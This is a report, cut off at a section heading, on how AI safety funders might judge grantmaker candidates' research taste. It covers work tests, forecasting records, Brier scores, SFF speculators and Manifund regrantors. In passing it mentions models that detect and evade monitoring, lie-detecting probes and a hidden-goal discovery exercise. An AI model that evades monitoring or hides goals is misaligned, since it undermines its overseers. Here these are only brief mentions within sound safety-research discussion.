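Coefficient Giving's 2025 work test took six to eight hours. In that time, a funder could reliably recognise only someone whose predictions are right about 70% of the time, and Wen's experiment gives little reason to expect many people to do that well on pairs this hard.

A funder that only wants to rank its candidates can accept less certainty about each one. If candidates' true accuracies average 55%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a six-hour test of 40 pairs would have a reliability of about 0.29, close to what two independent gradings of a mock grant evaluation might give. The test would be reasonable to add to a hiring process, but it would be a poor replacement for the rest of it.

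Easier pairs would help if they raised good candidates' scores but not weak candidates' scores. The funder could check this by trying the test on its own grantmakers and on people with no research experience.

Anyone taking the test at home can also cheat by searching for the paper that compares the two ideas. Wen's team discarded three judgments because the judge had already read about both ideas. The funder could supervise the test or use unpublished results.

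### What happens when someone carries out the ideas

Producing unpublished results takes a lot of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one research idea, spending 103 hours on average, or about 4,400 hours in total. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but couldn't change the main method.

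In an earlier study, experts had rated the written ideas. A new group of 58 experts rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
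| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

A funder relying on the first ratings would have preferred the AI's ideas. That advantage disappeared once people had carried out the projects. The human ideas then scored higher on average, although with 43 projects the difference may be due to chance.

The first ratings were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would be rated later. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the first and second ratings, and a moderately negative one for excitement about the AI's ideas. Unreliable ratings would produce some of this. If the first set had a reliability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.49, even if experts were judging exactly the same quality both times. But unreliable ratings wouldn't lower the average for AI ideas and leave excitement about human ideas almost unchanged.

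The second ratings are still opinions, and they measure whether a project made a good short paper, but these reviewers had the advantage of seeing the results. They noticed weaknesses in the AI's ideas that the first group had overlooked, which suggests another exercise. The funder could show candidates one of the original ideas, ask what is most likely to go wrong, and compare their answers with the problems that came up. This would take much less time than judging 153 pairs, and it is closer to what a grantmaker does with a proposal.

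### Experiments that experts predict better

Economists and psychologists seem to do better at predicting experiments on human behaviour. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics how hard people would work under different incentives. Nearly 10,000 participants did a task that involved quickly pressing the A and B keys on a keyboard. The academics saw the results for people who earned nothing, 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points, then predicted the results of 15 other treatments.

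The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field didn't predict who would be accurate. Experts as a group estimated the results more accurately than non-experts, but DellaVigna and Pope found no advantage for experts in ranking the treatments. The ranking task is the part of the experiment closest to Wen's, because picking the better of two research ideas also means ranking them.

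*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found similar results in a much larger set of 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts came from more than 4,700 people on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions before researchers publish. People tended to expect larger effects than the experiments found, but the average forecast was still quite informative. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference.

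They also found that people who forecast well in one study tended to do so in others, so there seems to be a lasting skill that a test could measure. In their data, confidence went with lower accuracy, but in the button-pressing study it was a somewhat useful guide, especially among non-experts. Because these results conflict, an interviewer shouldn't give a candidate credit for sounding sure.

Doing better than chance is a low standard, however. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) re-examined five studies in which scientists had forecast the results of experiments, including a 2015 study by Dreber and colleagues of whether published psychology findings would replicate (hold up when someone repeated the experiment). Simple rules, such as always predicting that an attempt to change people's behaviour will have no effect, did at least as well as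 the scientists. The original researchers hadn't made this comparison.

Several differences could explain why the economists looked so much better than Wen's judges. The economists started with the results of three treatments, and some of the other treatments obviously resembled those three. Each condition had hundreds of participants, so the results contained little random noise. In AI research, by contrast, a method can fail because of poorly chosen settings that its description never mentions.

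Averaging economists' guesses cancels out errors when some guess too high and others too low, but averaging the judgments of five AI researchers who all prefer mathematical ideas would not remove the errors caused by that preference. A funder also hires one person, who in the button-pressing study would probably have been less accurate than the group's average.

### What counts as taste in tests of AI models

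AI researchers face much the same problem as funders, because models can now produce hundreds of research ideas and nobody has time to try them all. Researchers have tried to measure whether models can choose well among ideas, and they have defined taste in different ways. A funder could use any of these definitions.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) treats a model as having taste if it can predict which of two ideas will score higher on a particular benchmark. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training on most of the pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored 77.1% on this task, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5 without special training. To get credit for a pair, a model had to choose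 correctly whichever idea came first, so guessing at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

The small model did poorly on other subjects. Even its best version got only 49.1% on pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. Some of its explanations were also bad. One version's explanation tended to be that the chosen idea was more recent, even though the descriptions gave no dates. A candidate could also get a good score for bad reasons, so the funder should ask for reasons too.

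In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) define taste as agreement with a research community. They gave models the literature on four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. To set a human standard, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled each other. The models' proposals reached about 26% of that standard for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

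A higher score on this measure may not mean better judgment. Models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did. In machine learning systems, for example, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 matched 4.3% of the content of human ideas when it could choose its own topic, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 matched 1.4%.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether the proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that people had missed. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated these the worst. This is some evidence that the measure detects weak ideas, although the experts may share the community's opinions. The measure would still be a strange test for a grantmaker, because someone who proposed the right missing project would get no credit.

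An earlier attempt, *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), tested whether models could predict how quickly papers collect citations. The models predicted this badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure.

In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, Roytburg and Feng (2026) treat taste as knowing which experiment to run next. They showed models the main finding of each of four AI safety papers and hid the other experiments. Each model then gave up to 64 guesses at what the hidden experiments were. Together, the models guessed all eight experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Scores varied more by paper than by model.

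The five experiments that every model missed all concerned inoculation prompting, a training technique that the main finding didn't mention. Roytburg and Feng acknowledge that some of the models' suggestions for that paper were good experiments, but they received no credit because the paper hadn't included them. A researcher commenting on the study pointed out errors in its check for whether models had memorised the papers, and worried about the small samples. The commenter had also found it hard to choose papers for a similar test, because researchers often have several justifiable ways to continue.

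This format would suit an interview, with some changes. Instead of making 64 suggestions, a candidate could read a surprising finding and propose the three experiments that would best show whether it is real. Graders should accept a good experiment that isn't in the paper. This would again rely on their own judgment, but whether an experiment rules out an alternative explanation is a narrower question than whether an agenda deserves money.

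### Models as answer keys and baselines

When nobody has run the experiment, a funder might want to use a model's predictions as the answer key, but the test would have to be much longer to make up for the model's mistakes. Suppose the key is right 77% of the time, the candidate is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The candidate's answers will match the key on about 55.4% of pairs, so the candidate's lead over a guesser shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.4. Detecting that lead would take about 530 pairs and 80 hours, instead of 153 pairs and 23 hours. If the model and the candidate tend to make the same mistakes, the candidate will also earn points for those mistakes.

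The 77% figure comes from questions like those the model trained on. Models do worse on the kind of judgment a safety funder cares about. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model. Before discussing them, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig's team kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after a discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. Other researchers agreed with that person's choice on an estimated 77% of these pairs.

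The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. An answer key with this fault would penalise candidates who noticed that a proposal had answered a bad question well.

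The researchers' own choices would make a better answer key, but scoring candidates against them would measure agreement with experienced people rather than correctness. Agreement is much easier to test, since about two dozen pairs would distinguish a candidate who agrees with the key 77% of the time from one who guesses. However, the researchers may not have considered their choices very carefully. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Baig's team analysed those discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 23% to different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise.

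Models are more useful as a baseline. Before giving a test to candidates, the funder can check how well current models and some simple rules do on it. If a model gets most of the questions right, a candidate's high score may mean only that they used the model. A candidate who is often right where the model is wrong can correct some of its errors, even if their total score is no higher. The funder would need to repeat the check for each hiring round because models keep improving.

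The simple rules matter because a test may have an unexpected shortcut. Wen's team tested their model on 33 pairs that used results from Si's experiment, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, and it got 21 right. If new ideas usually lose to existing methods, someone who always predicted that the new idea would lose could do as well as the model without understanding any of the ideas. A funder can prevent this by including equal numbers of successes and failures.

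### What a correct prediction leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would demonstrate only some of the skills a safety funder needs. Someone who can tell which of two jailbreaking methods works better may not know whether jailbreaking research deserves another $5 million. A monitoring technique that does best on today's benchmarks may fail on models that can detect the monitoring. Conceptual research often has no benchmark, so a test based on benchmark results would leave it out.

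In safety research, an idea that fails can also be worth more than one that succeeds. Suppose a company plans to rely on a probe to detect when its model is lying, and a grant funds an experiment showing that the probe misses most lies. A test of how well candidates predict which ideas work would give credit to a candidate who predicted the probe's failure, but it wouldn't measure how well they judge whether the experiment was worth funding. It may well have been, because the company would otherwise have trusted the probe.

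A funder could show the candidate a plan for an experiment that one of its grantees has finished but not yet published, and ask them to predict the result. It could then ask what the funder should do differently if the result were the opposite of the prediction. The funder can check the prediction against the experiment's result, but people have to grade the answer to the second question.

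## Reviewing a candidate's past predictions

Many candidates made predictions about AI research long before they applied, and a funder can check how these turned out. These predictions can cover a whole research agenda, which would take too long to follow in a hiring test, and the candidates made them without knowing that an employer would read them.

Funders can look at several kinds of record. Some candidates have an account on a public forecasting platform such as Metaculus, which scores people's probability estimates once the answers are known. Others have written dated posts, or memos for an employer, about which research agendas would succeed or stall. A researcher may keep a log of what they expected before each experiment. A candidate may also be able to show that they supported some work before most people valued it, for instance by joining a team or recommending its first paper.

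Forecasts on a prediction platform need the least interpretation, because the site stores the exact question, date and probability. A post has a date but rarely a probability. A candidate could have edited a private log since writing it. Early support shows what a candidate chose to back, but not how confident they were or what else they backed at the time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

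$$B = 2(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a 75% forecast that comes true, which scores 0.125. If the event hadn't happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 every time. (Some platforms leave out the doubling, so their scores run from 0 to 1.)

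Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.32 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.40 if they exaggerate to 100% or hedge to 60%.

A useful forecaster needs to be well calibrated and also able to tell which projects are more likely to succeed, an ability forecasting researchers call discrimination. Suppose five of ten research projects succeed. One candidate gave all ten a 50% chance. Another gave an 80% chance to five projects, four of which succeeded, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which succeeded. Both candidates are perfectly calibrated, but only the second could help a funder choose between the projects. The second also has a better average Brier score (0.32, compared with 0.50 for the first; lower is better). In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov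 and Himmelstein (2023) found that discrimination predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions better than calibration did, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.36 respectively.

### Evidence that forecasting skill lasts

Most of the evidence comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2011. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of online volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

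*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If their earlier results had merely been luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. Working with other superforecasters may have helped them, so the result doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from individual skill.

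Atanasov and Himmelstein avoided the problem by studying 515 people in the project who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21, and accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Forecasters' rankings in one season correlated with those in the next at only 0.37 to 0.44. A funder should pay more attention to these lower figures, because it also wants to predict later performance from an old record.

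A second IARPA tournament gave similar results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared each person's accuracy on earlier and later questions. The correlation was 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 paid participants.

They also found that a track record became more informative than intelligence tests and questionnaires once about 20 of the tournament's questions had resolved. At first, the useful part of the record was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they revised their opinions. Accuracy became the best predictor only after more than 40 questions. In the newsletter post *The forecasting proficiency test*, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project writes that it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck.

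The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for graders, gives a rough estimate of how reliable a shorter record would be. The estimates in the table are based on the correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 and the average number of questions people answered.

| Resolved questions | Reliability, paid participants | Reliability, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
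| 100 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, are more optimistic about short records. They looked for superforecasters in a pool of 314 people, 195 of whom took part fully. They used six questions to identify superforecasters and eight to confirm the result, and they report that the method worked. But if six questions have a reliability of 0.20 to 0.44, luck will account for more than half of the variation in scores on those six questions.

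### Candidates without a record

Few candidates will have 100 scored forecasts. Mark Himmelstein and others at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a one-hour test for people with no track record. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* that a person answers each question with five increasing values that describe how likely they think different outcomes are.

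The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a funder that set its pass mark there would reject the other third.

The reasoning tasks are useful even without the forecasting questions. One checks whether people wrongly treat a 9-in-100 chance as larger than a 1-in-10 chance. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues gave a set of these tasks to groups of 170 and 1,194 people. Scores correlated with later forecasting accuracy at about 0.7 in both groups. In the smaller group, a 17-minute selection of the tasks still correlated at 0.61.

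These tests would probably be less informative about a funder's applicants than about the general public. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tasks are better at distinguishing among weak forecasters than among strong ones, and people who apply to be grantmakers are likely to find them easy. If applicants' scores vary half as much as the general public's, the narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.67 to about 0.41.

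### Whether the skill carries over to research

No published study appears to have tested whether people who forecast world events well are also good at judging research agendas or choosing grants. The closest evidence is about how far accuracy carries over from one kind of forecast to another.

Tetlock's 2005 study compared political experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialities. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation between the two as 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. The correlations between short-term and long-term forecasts were higher, at 0.53 and 0.44. So some forecasting skill carries over within politics, but less of it probably carries over to alignment research, where the subject is less familiar and feedback is slower.

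Forecasting medical research is closer to a grantmaker's work. When physicians predicted the results of clinical trials, those who had worked on a trial were no more accurate about it than outsiders. The physicians' h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, did not correlate with accuracy. A similar study found a weak correlation of 0.15. If this also holds in AI safety, a funder can't infer from a strong publication record that someone predicts results well. Wen's experiment is another reason for caution, because the AI researchers in it did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas.

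Forecasting platforms also choose the questions and define what counts as an answer, which grantmakers have to do themselves. For example, a grantmaker has to work out that a monitoring project's success depends on access to a company's models before anyone can estimate the probability of getting it. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 110 days on average, whereas it may take years to learn whether a research agenda was worth funding.

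Good forecasters' habits may carry over to grantmaking better than their knowledge does. In the forecasting tournaments, accurate forecasters spent more time on their predictions and revised them often, in small steps. A grantmaker who reassesses a two-year grant this way will notice sooner if it is going wrong. For now, a funder should treat a good score for predicting world events as evidence of careful reasoning, and give more weight to predictions about AI research.

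A candidate can get an excellent Brier score on a forecasting platform by choosing easy questions and forecasting close to the deadline, when outcomes are easier to predict. The funder should therefore compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question at the same time.

This comparison also exposes candidates who copy the crowd, who can otherwise look very skilled. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, which tests AI systems and people on the same questions. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse on market questions than they would have by repeating the market price they were shown, and no forecaster had convincingly beaten that price.

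Candidates may also copy their forecasts from an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that models had matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had dismissed an earlier claim of parity as "noise in a small sample". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, however, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even if models are slightly worse than superforecasters, they are good enough that a candidate's recent forecasts may reveal little about the candidate.

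### What ten predictions can show

A candidate for a technical job might have made ten clear predictions about AI research, each with 80% confidence. A funder that required at least eight to be correct would reject about 32% of perfectly calibrated candidates. It would also accept about 17% of overconfident candidates whose predictions are right only 60% of the time. With 50 predictions and a pass mark of 36, each kind of mistake would happen only 5–6% of the time.

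A large applicant pool makes luck harder to rule out. If 100 people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, about five would get at least eight right.

These calculations assume that the predictions are independent, which they often aren't. Someone who believed in 2022 that interpretability would progress quickly might have predicted better tools, more researchers and wider use by companies. All three predictions could depend on whether that one belief was right, so ten such predictions might provide only as much information as three or four independent ones.

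### Hindsight and selective reporting

Suppose a candidate wrote in 2023 that an agenda was "promising but faces serious obstacles". This fits almost any outcome, because the candidate can point to "promising" if the agenda succeeded and to "serious obstacles" if it stalled. A sympathetic reader who already knows what happened may not notice that the candidate predicted nothing. "No AI company will use this method in a released model by the end of 2025" is much more useful, even if it turned out to be wrong.

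Candidates also remember their successes better than their failures. A person who made 30 predictions and was right half the time has 15 successes to choose from, more than enough to fill an application. A selective list needn't be dishonest, because people naturally reread and share the posts that turned out to be right. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* notes that evaluating past forecasts usually requires a systematic record of them.

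A candidate who recommended a now-famous paper before anyone else may also have recommended 40 others that nobody remembers. If the candidate made recommendations publicly, a funder could look through all of them from that year.

### Fashion and changes of mind

A prediction can also come true for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, thinks it is now probably too popular compared with other alignment research. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he attributed its popularity partly to good tutorials, the romance of understanding alien minds and how little it takes to get started. A candidate might have correctly predicted the field's growth from these factors without knowing whether the research would make AI safer.

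Nanda had also become less hopeful about the research itself. He had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but by 2025 he saw no realistic way to do this in time. The summary of the interview describes his view as moving from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". One reason was that in his team's experiments, simple probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods did.

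Whether a change like this counts for or against someone's research taste depends partly on how confident they were beforehand. If Nanda had given the ambitious version a 10% chance, its failure would have added only 0.02 to his Brier score, and pursuing it could still have been sensible. However, "low chance" comes from a summary written after he changed his mind. A reviewer should look for an earlier document that shows how confident he was at the time.

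In research on forecasters, people who revised their forecasts in large steps tended to be less accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between the size of their revisions and their errors. A sudden reversal in a candidate's views may therefore be a slightly bad sign. But a gradual change can look sudden if the candidate's only public statements are several years apart, so the funder should ask what happened in between.

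It also matters when and why the person changed their mind. Someone who gave up on an agenda after most of the field did may only have been following others. Nanda leads an interpretability team and had good reasons to keep defending the ambitious version of interpretability, yet he cited his own team's results against it. That is evidence that he learns from experiments, but not that he chose the right problem in the first place. A critic who always dismissed interpretability deserves credit only if their reasons match what went wrong.

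Opinion of a research agenda may change more than once. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate concepts, were once the field's biggest bet. They did worse than simple probes at finding concepts that researchers already knew to look for, but the teams that used them won a competition at Anthropic to discover a model's hidden goal. A candidate who predicted that sparse autoencoders would disappoint was right by the first test but wrong by the second. The funder should decide which test matters before reading the prediction, or it may pick the one that makes the candidate look better.

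### A fair way to review predictions

The funder should ask every candidate for the same thing, such as all the predictions about AI research they can find from a particular two-year period, with dates and links where possible. The funder should also say that it wants the failures included and that nobody will be rejected for having some. A list without failures should raise suspicion. If someone makes 20 independent predictions at 80% confidence and is well calibrated, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%. A candidate who reports no failures may have been underconfident or may have left some predictions out.

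Before anyone looks up the outcomes, two people should separately write down what would make each prediction true or false. They can drop any prediction whose criteria they disagree on. A third person, who doesn't know which candidate made which prediction, can then check what happened. The reviewers should also note what most researchers expected at the time, because predicting that models would get larger took no special insight.

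For predictions that haven't resolved yet, the funder could score candidates by how close their predictions were to the consensus. In the Good Judgment Project, this score had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions. But it penalises people who rightly disagree, as does marking candidates against staff consensus.

The candidate should then explain the reasoning behind two successes and two failures, using what they wrote at the time if possible. In the forecasting tournaments, people whose written explanations compared the question with similar past cases or considered opposing arguments were somewhat more accurate. The correlations with accuracy were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so an interviewer shouldn't give much credit for the style of an explanation. Interviewers can learn more by checking whether a successful prediction came true for the reason the candidate gave. If a candidate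 predicted that a monitoring technique would fail because models would learn to evade it, but it failed because it cost too much to run, the candidate was partly lucky.

Some good candidates will have no past predictions to submit, because they are new to the field or made all their predictions inside a company that doesn't let them share documents. The funder shouldn't penalize them. It could ask all its finalists to forecast 20 or 30 questions about AI research that resolve within a few weeks. The funder won't learn much about any one person from so few answers. But if it keeps the forecasts from several hiring rounds and compares them with how the people it hired perform, it can begin to find out whether better forecasters make better grantmakers.

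## Grants a candidate has made, and trial posts

Someone who has already made grants has had to find projects, judge the people behind them and decide how much money each project should get, as well as predict which research will succeed. A few arrangements let people do this part-time or for a few months, so a funder can see how they make real grants before offering them a permanent job.

### Temporary recommenders

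The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving and brings in new recommenders for each funding round. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people recommended $34.33 million in the 2025 round, an average of almost $3 million each. The fund invites candidates from a list it draws up with its donors. For 2026, it also asked the public to suggest people with particular expertise.

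Recommenders can revise their curves for the value of each further dollar as they discuss the applicants, so the curves could show how someone updates, which a one-day test barely tests. A recommender who marks a project down after learning that its lead researcher is leaving has a good reason, but one whose curves all move towards those of the most senior person in the group may just be deferring. The fund keeps this data private, so another funder would have to rely on the candidate's own notes.

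The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recommenders to skim every eligible application but not to evaluate each one fully, so a low figure for one project may mean only that the recommender was busy.

Recommenders also reach very different conclusions. In 2025 they worked in three groups, any of which could support any eligible applicant. The main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, while a group with a special interest in freedom recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, the main group recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom group $77,000. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the groups had different aims and a further dollar is worth less once another group has funded an applicant. Still, how good a candidate's record in such a round looks depends a good deal on whose opinions the funder compares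 it with.

### Speculation grantors

Most applicants reach the recommenders through a speculator, a trusted person with a budget for quick grants between rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Each can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. The speculator's budget then rises or falls depending on what the recommenders think of the grant.

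In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to an organisation. In the next round, the recommenders put a value on those $50,000. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as worth $1, so Alice's grant can be worth at most $50,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the software ignores her own opinion. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the speculators' budgets in total, and each speculator gets a share in proportion to the value of their grants:

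$$\text{new budget} = \text{old budget} - \text{grant} + v \times \frac{S}{V}$$

Here $v$ is the value of Alice's grant, $V$ is the total value of all the speculators' grants, and $S$ is the amount Tallinn puts back. If $v$ is $33,000 and $S/V$ is 3, Alice gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000.

A growing budget may be very weak evidence of research taste, because growth also depends on $S/V$. When $S/V$ is 3, Alice breaks even if the recommenders value her grant at a third of the maximum. If $S/V$ were 1, no grant could make her budget grow, however good it was. A funder that wants to compare speculators should look at value per dollar granted, which is 66 cents for Alice, and compare only grants from the same round.

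Even this ratio rewards some habits that have little to do with taste. The recommenders' curves never rise, so they value an organisation's first $10,000 at least as much as its next $10,000. A speculator can therefore score well by making small grants to organisations that everyone already likes. Speculators who back unpopular research will tend to lose budget, though the fund lets them do this.

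The score also doesn't depend on what the research achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. In the 2025 round, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000 from speculators when the recommenders concluded that it should get $85,000. Either the speculators or the recommenders may have misjudged it, but the budget adjustment treats the recommenders as right.

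Recommenders also rarely find good projects that no speculator funded, because more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant.

### If temporary recommenders can do it

Scott Alexander objected to Coefficient Giving's hiring bar, arguing that temporary recommenders already seem to do the job. He named five organisations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Recommenders were already funding groups like these because the groups seemed good and short of money.

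Muehlhauser replied that active grantmaking takes far more time and context, and he gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard. It might have only recently become able to spend more, or it might be waiting because nobody had time to investigate it. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to each applicant.

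His point about active grantmaking also limits what a funder can learn from a recommender's record. Choosing well among applications is good evidence that someone can do the passive part of the job, but weaker evidence that they could start a project from nothing. Recommenders are allowed to invite organisations to apply, so an interviewer can ask whether the candidate did so and what came of it. Support for a well-known group such as METR reveals little about the candidate, because many other people would have made the same choice. The interviewer can learn more from the applicants that most other recommenders hadn't heard of.

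### Regrantors

For 2025, Manifund offered each of its regrantors a budget of $100,000 or more and encouraged them to seed new projects with $5,000 to $50,000. It looks for regrantors with good taste in projects and people, contacts that other funders lack, and ideally at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants. It prefers people who aren't already grantmakers, so its regrantors are natural candidates for another funder to consider.

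The grants are also public, often with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. Neel Nanda, for example, asked Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, to apply, and gave it $200,000. When he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he wrote that it had fallen through the cracks between other funders. He had evidently considered why nobody else had funded it, and whether they knew something he didn't. A mock evaluation can't easily test whether a candidate does this, since the candidate doesn't know who else has seen the proposal.

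Repeated grants show how a regrantor responds to new information. Joel Becker, who works at METR, gave AI Digest, a website that explains AI, $20,000 in July 2025, another $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December. An interviewer could ask what he had learned before each decision. Becker has also written that his updated opinion of another grantee, Lyptus Research, was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". The interviewer could ask about that deferral and what he checked for himself.

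Some of the best evidence concerns proposals that didn't exist until a regrantor got involved. In 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so he could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. To make the grant, Becker had to notice that a capable person was hesitating over something cheap and useful.

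Some regrantors' records provide much more evidence than others. Ryan Kidd made nearly 40 of the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 programme, mostly for $10,000 or less. Richard Ngo made three, one of them for $100,000. Two regrantors gave away only $100 each. In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, plex complained that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. A commenter on Manifund's side agreed that they gave less than Manifund would like, and said that many grants go out in the last months of the year. A regrantor may make few grants because of high standards or because a demanding job leaves little time.

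A candidate's good record can also owe more to their contacts than to their judgment. Manifund encourages regrantors to fund people in their networks whom larger funders haven't noticed, so someone at a leading AI company may meet better applicants. Manifund also tells regrantors to "fund people, not projects". If a regrantor follows this advice, their grants will be better evidence of how they judge people than of their research taste.

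### The fellowship at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's technical team can watch people do the job. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows a place on the team as flexible junior grantmakers. They co-lead grant investigations, plan projects that could include founding new organisations, and help shape the team's strategy. They get about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker, and their mentors include Mendel and Max Nadeau, both grantmakers on the team.

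Fellows may pitch neglected research to people who could carry it out, which no written test includes. If a fellow talks to ten researchers and none of them is interested, a mentor who sat in on some of the calls can tell whether the idea or the pitch was at fault. The mentor can also check the fellow's opinions of people. If the fellow thinks an applicant is brilliant but disorganised, within a few weeks the team may have talked to the applicant's former colleagues and seen whether a revised budget arrived on time.

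A fellowship should also reflect a candidate's typical performance more closely than a work test does, provided it lasts about two months, the time Open Philanthropy needed to judge people in its 2018 trial.

Fellows are hard to compare with each other, however. Their tasks depend on the team's needs and their own strengths, so one might investigate grants while another drafts a request for proposals. Because fellows and mentors investigate grants together, even the mentor may not remember who thought of the decisive question. Fellows will also pick up the team's opinions. The team could ask fellows to write down a recommendation before they hear the mentor's, then have an uninvolved colleague read both without knowing who wrote which.

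The team chooses its fellows for much the same qualities it looks for in grantmakers, so if its usual methods overlook a certain kind of talented person, that person probably won't get a fellowship either.

### Whether programme managers choose better than reviewers

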